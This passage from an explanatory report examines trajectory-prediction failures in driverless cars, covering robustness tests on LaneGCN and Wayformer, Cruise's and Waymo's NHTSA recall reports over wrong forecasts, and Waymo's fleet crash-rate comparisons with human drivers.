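Bahari and colleagues also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for real roads that resembled their altered ones and found places where LaneGCN's forecast left the road. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model fails in any of these places.

Wayformer, a newer predictor, has the same weakness. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) repeats the test on it and reports that altering the roads raised its off-road score, where lower is better, from 0.68 to 4.16 on Argoverse 2 and from 2.73 to 8.89 on nuScenes. Adding a training loss that penalises leaving the road lowered the scores on altered roads to 1.69 and 7.41. But it also lowered the scores on the original roads, to 0.28 and 1.58, so Wayformer remained about as sensitive to unfamiliar road shapes. Altering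 the roads still multiplied its score by about six on Argoverse 2 and by nearly five on nuScenes.

### Two recalls over wrong forecasts

In the United States, manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Two of these reports concern forecasts made by driverless cars.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) covers 80 driving systems and one crash on June 3, 2022. A Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic without a protected signal. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that this car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the junction. The oncoming car then left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the rear right side of the Cruise car.

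This is almost the reverse of the fault on blind turns. A forecaster that only extended the other car's motion would have correctly predicted that it would go straight. Cruise attributed its software's forecast of a turn to the car's being in the right-turn lane, so the software apparently gave more weight to the lane than to the motion. A turn lane is usually good evidence of where a driver is going, but this driver ignored it. The car's speed was evidence against a turn. By the formula that Bahari and colleagues use, a car at 40 mph cannot take a bend with a radius of less than about 47 m. Most street corners are much tighter, so the car would have had to brake sharply first.

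Cruise described the event as rare, with one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. One event is too few to estimate a rate precisely, and the figure is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one in 22,000. It also leaves out wrong forecasts that had no consequences. The filing lists the cause of the defect as "NR", for "not reported". The police report put most of the fault on the other driver. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), an attachment to the filing, NHTSA suggested filing the recall to inform the public. Cruise suspended such left turns until it had updated the software, and concluded that the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

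Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 driving systems. On December 11, 2023, in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt.

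Waymo said that its software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a towed pickup that stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the truck. A vehicle's heading normally shows which way it will go. If the software relied on that regularity, this would be a clear case of spurious correlation, because the pickup's motion depended on the tow truck and not on its own heading. But the report does not describe how the forecast went wrong, and its cause field contains "NR". Waymo called the situation "exceptionally rare", which describes how often its cars would meet it, not what was in the training data. The second collision is a reminder that cars with the same software can repeat the same mistake.

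Both companies therefore attribute their failures to rare situations, and neither blames skewed training data or a misleading cue. Neither case was a missed turn, since Cruise's software predicted a turn that did not happen and the pickup was under tow.

### Crash rates over all driving

Two recalls are not enough to tell how often wrong forecasts cause harm. Fleet crash rates include crashes caused by such forecasts but do not separate them from other crashes. On its safety page in November 2026, Waymo compared 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, with estimates for human drivers on surface streets in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95 per cent lower. The human figures include an allowance for injury crashes not reported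 to the police, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Reductions in injury crashes ranged from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco. In Atlanta, where Waymo has driven the fewest miles, the reduction was 87 per cent. These figures do not suggest that Waymo does worse in newer places, but they are not a transfer test like those of Feng and colleagues, because Waymo chose these cities and could prepare its software for them.

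Waymo also divides the crashes by type. Its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have been in about 404. Of all these figures, this comparison is the most relevant to turns, and it makes it very unlikely that bad forecasts at junctions often lead to injuries in Waymo's fleet. But it is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts are, because a cautious planner can wait when a forecast is uncertain, and the injury figures leave out wrong forecasts that lead only to an awkward stop or a scraped bumper. They also leave out the two collisions with the towed pickup, because nobody was hurt.

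The reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, 88 for Waymo against about 169 for human drivers. A car that brakes for a turn that never happens, as Cruise's did, could be hit from behind. The count includes crashes regardless of fault and does not separate those that followed a wrong forecast, so it can't show whether such braking often leads to a crash.
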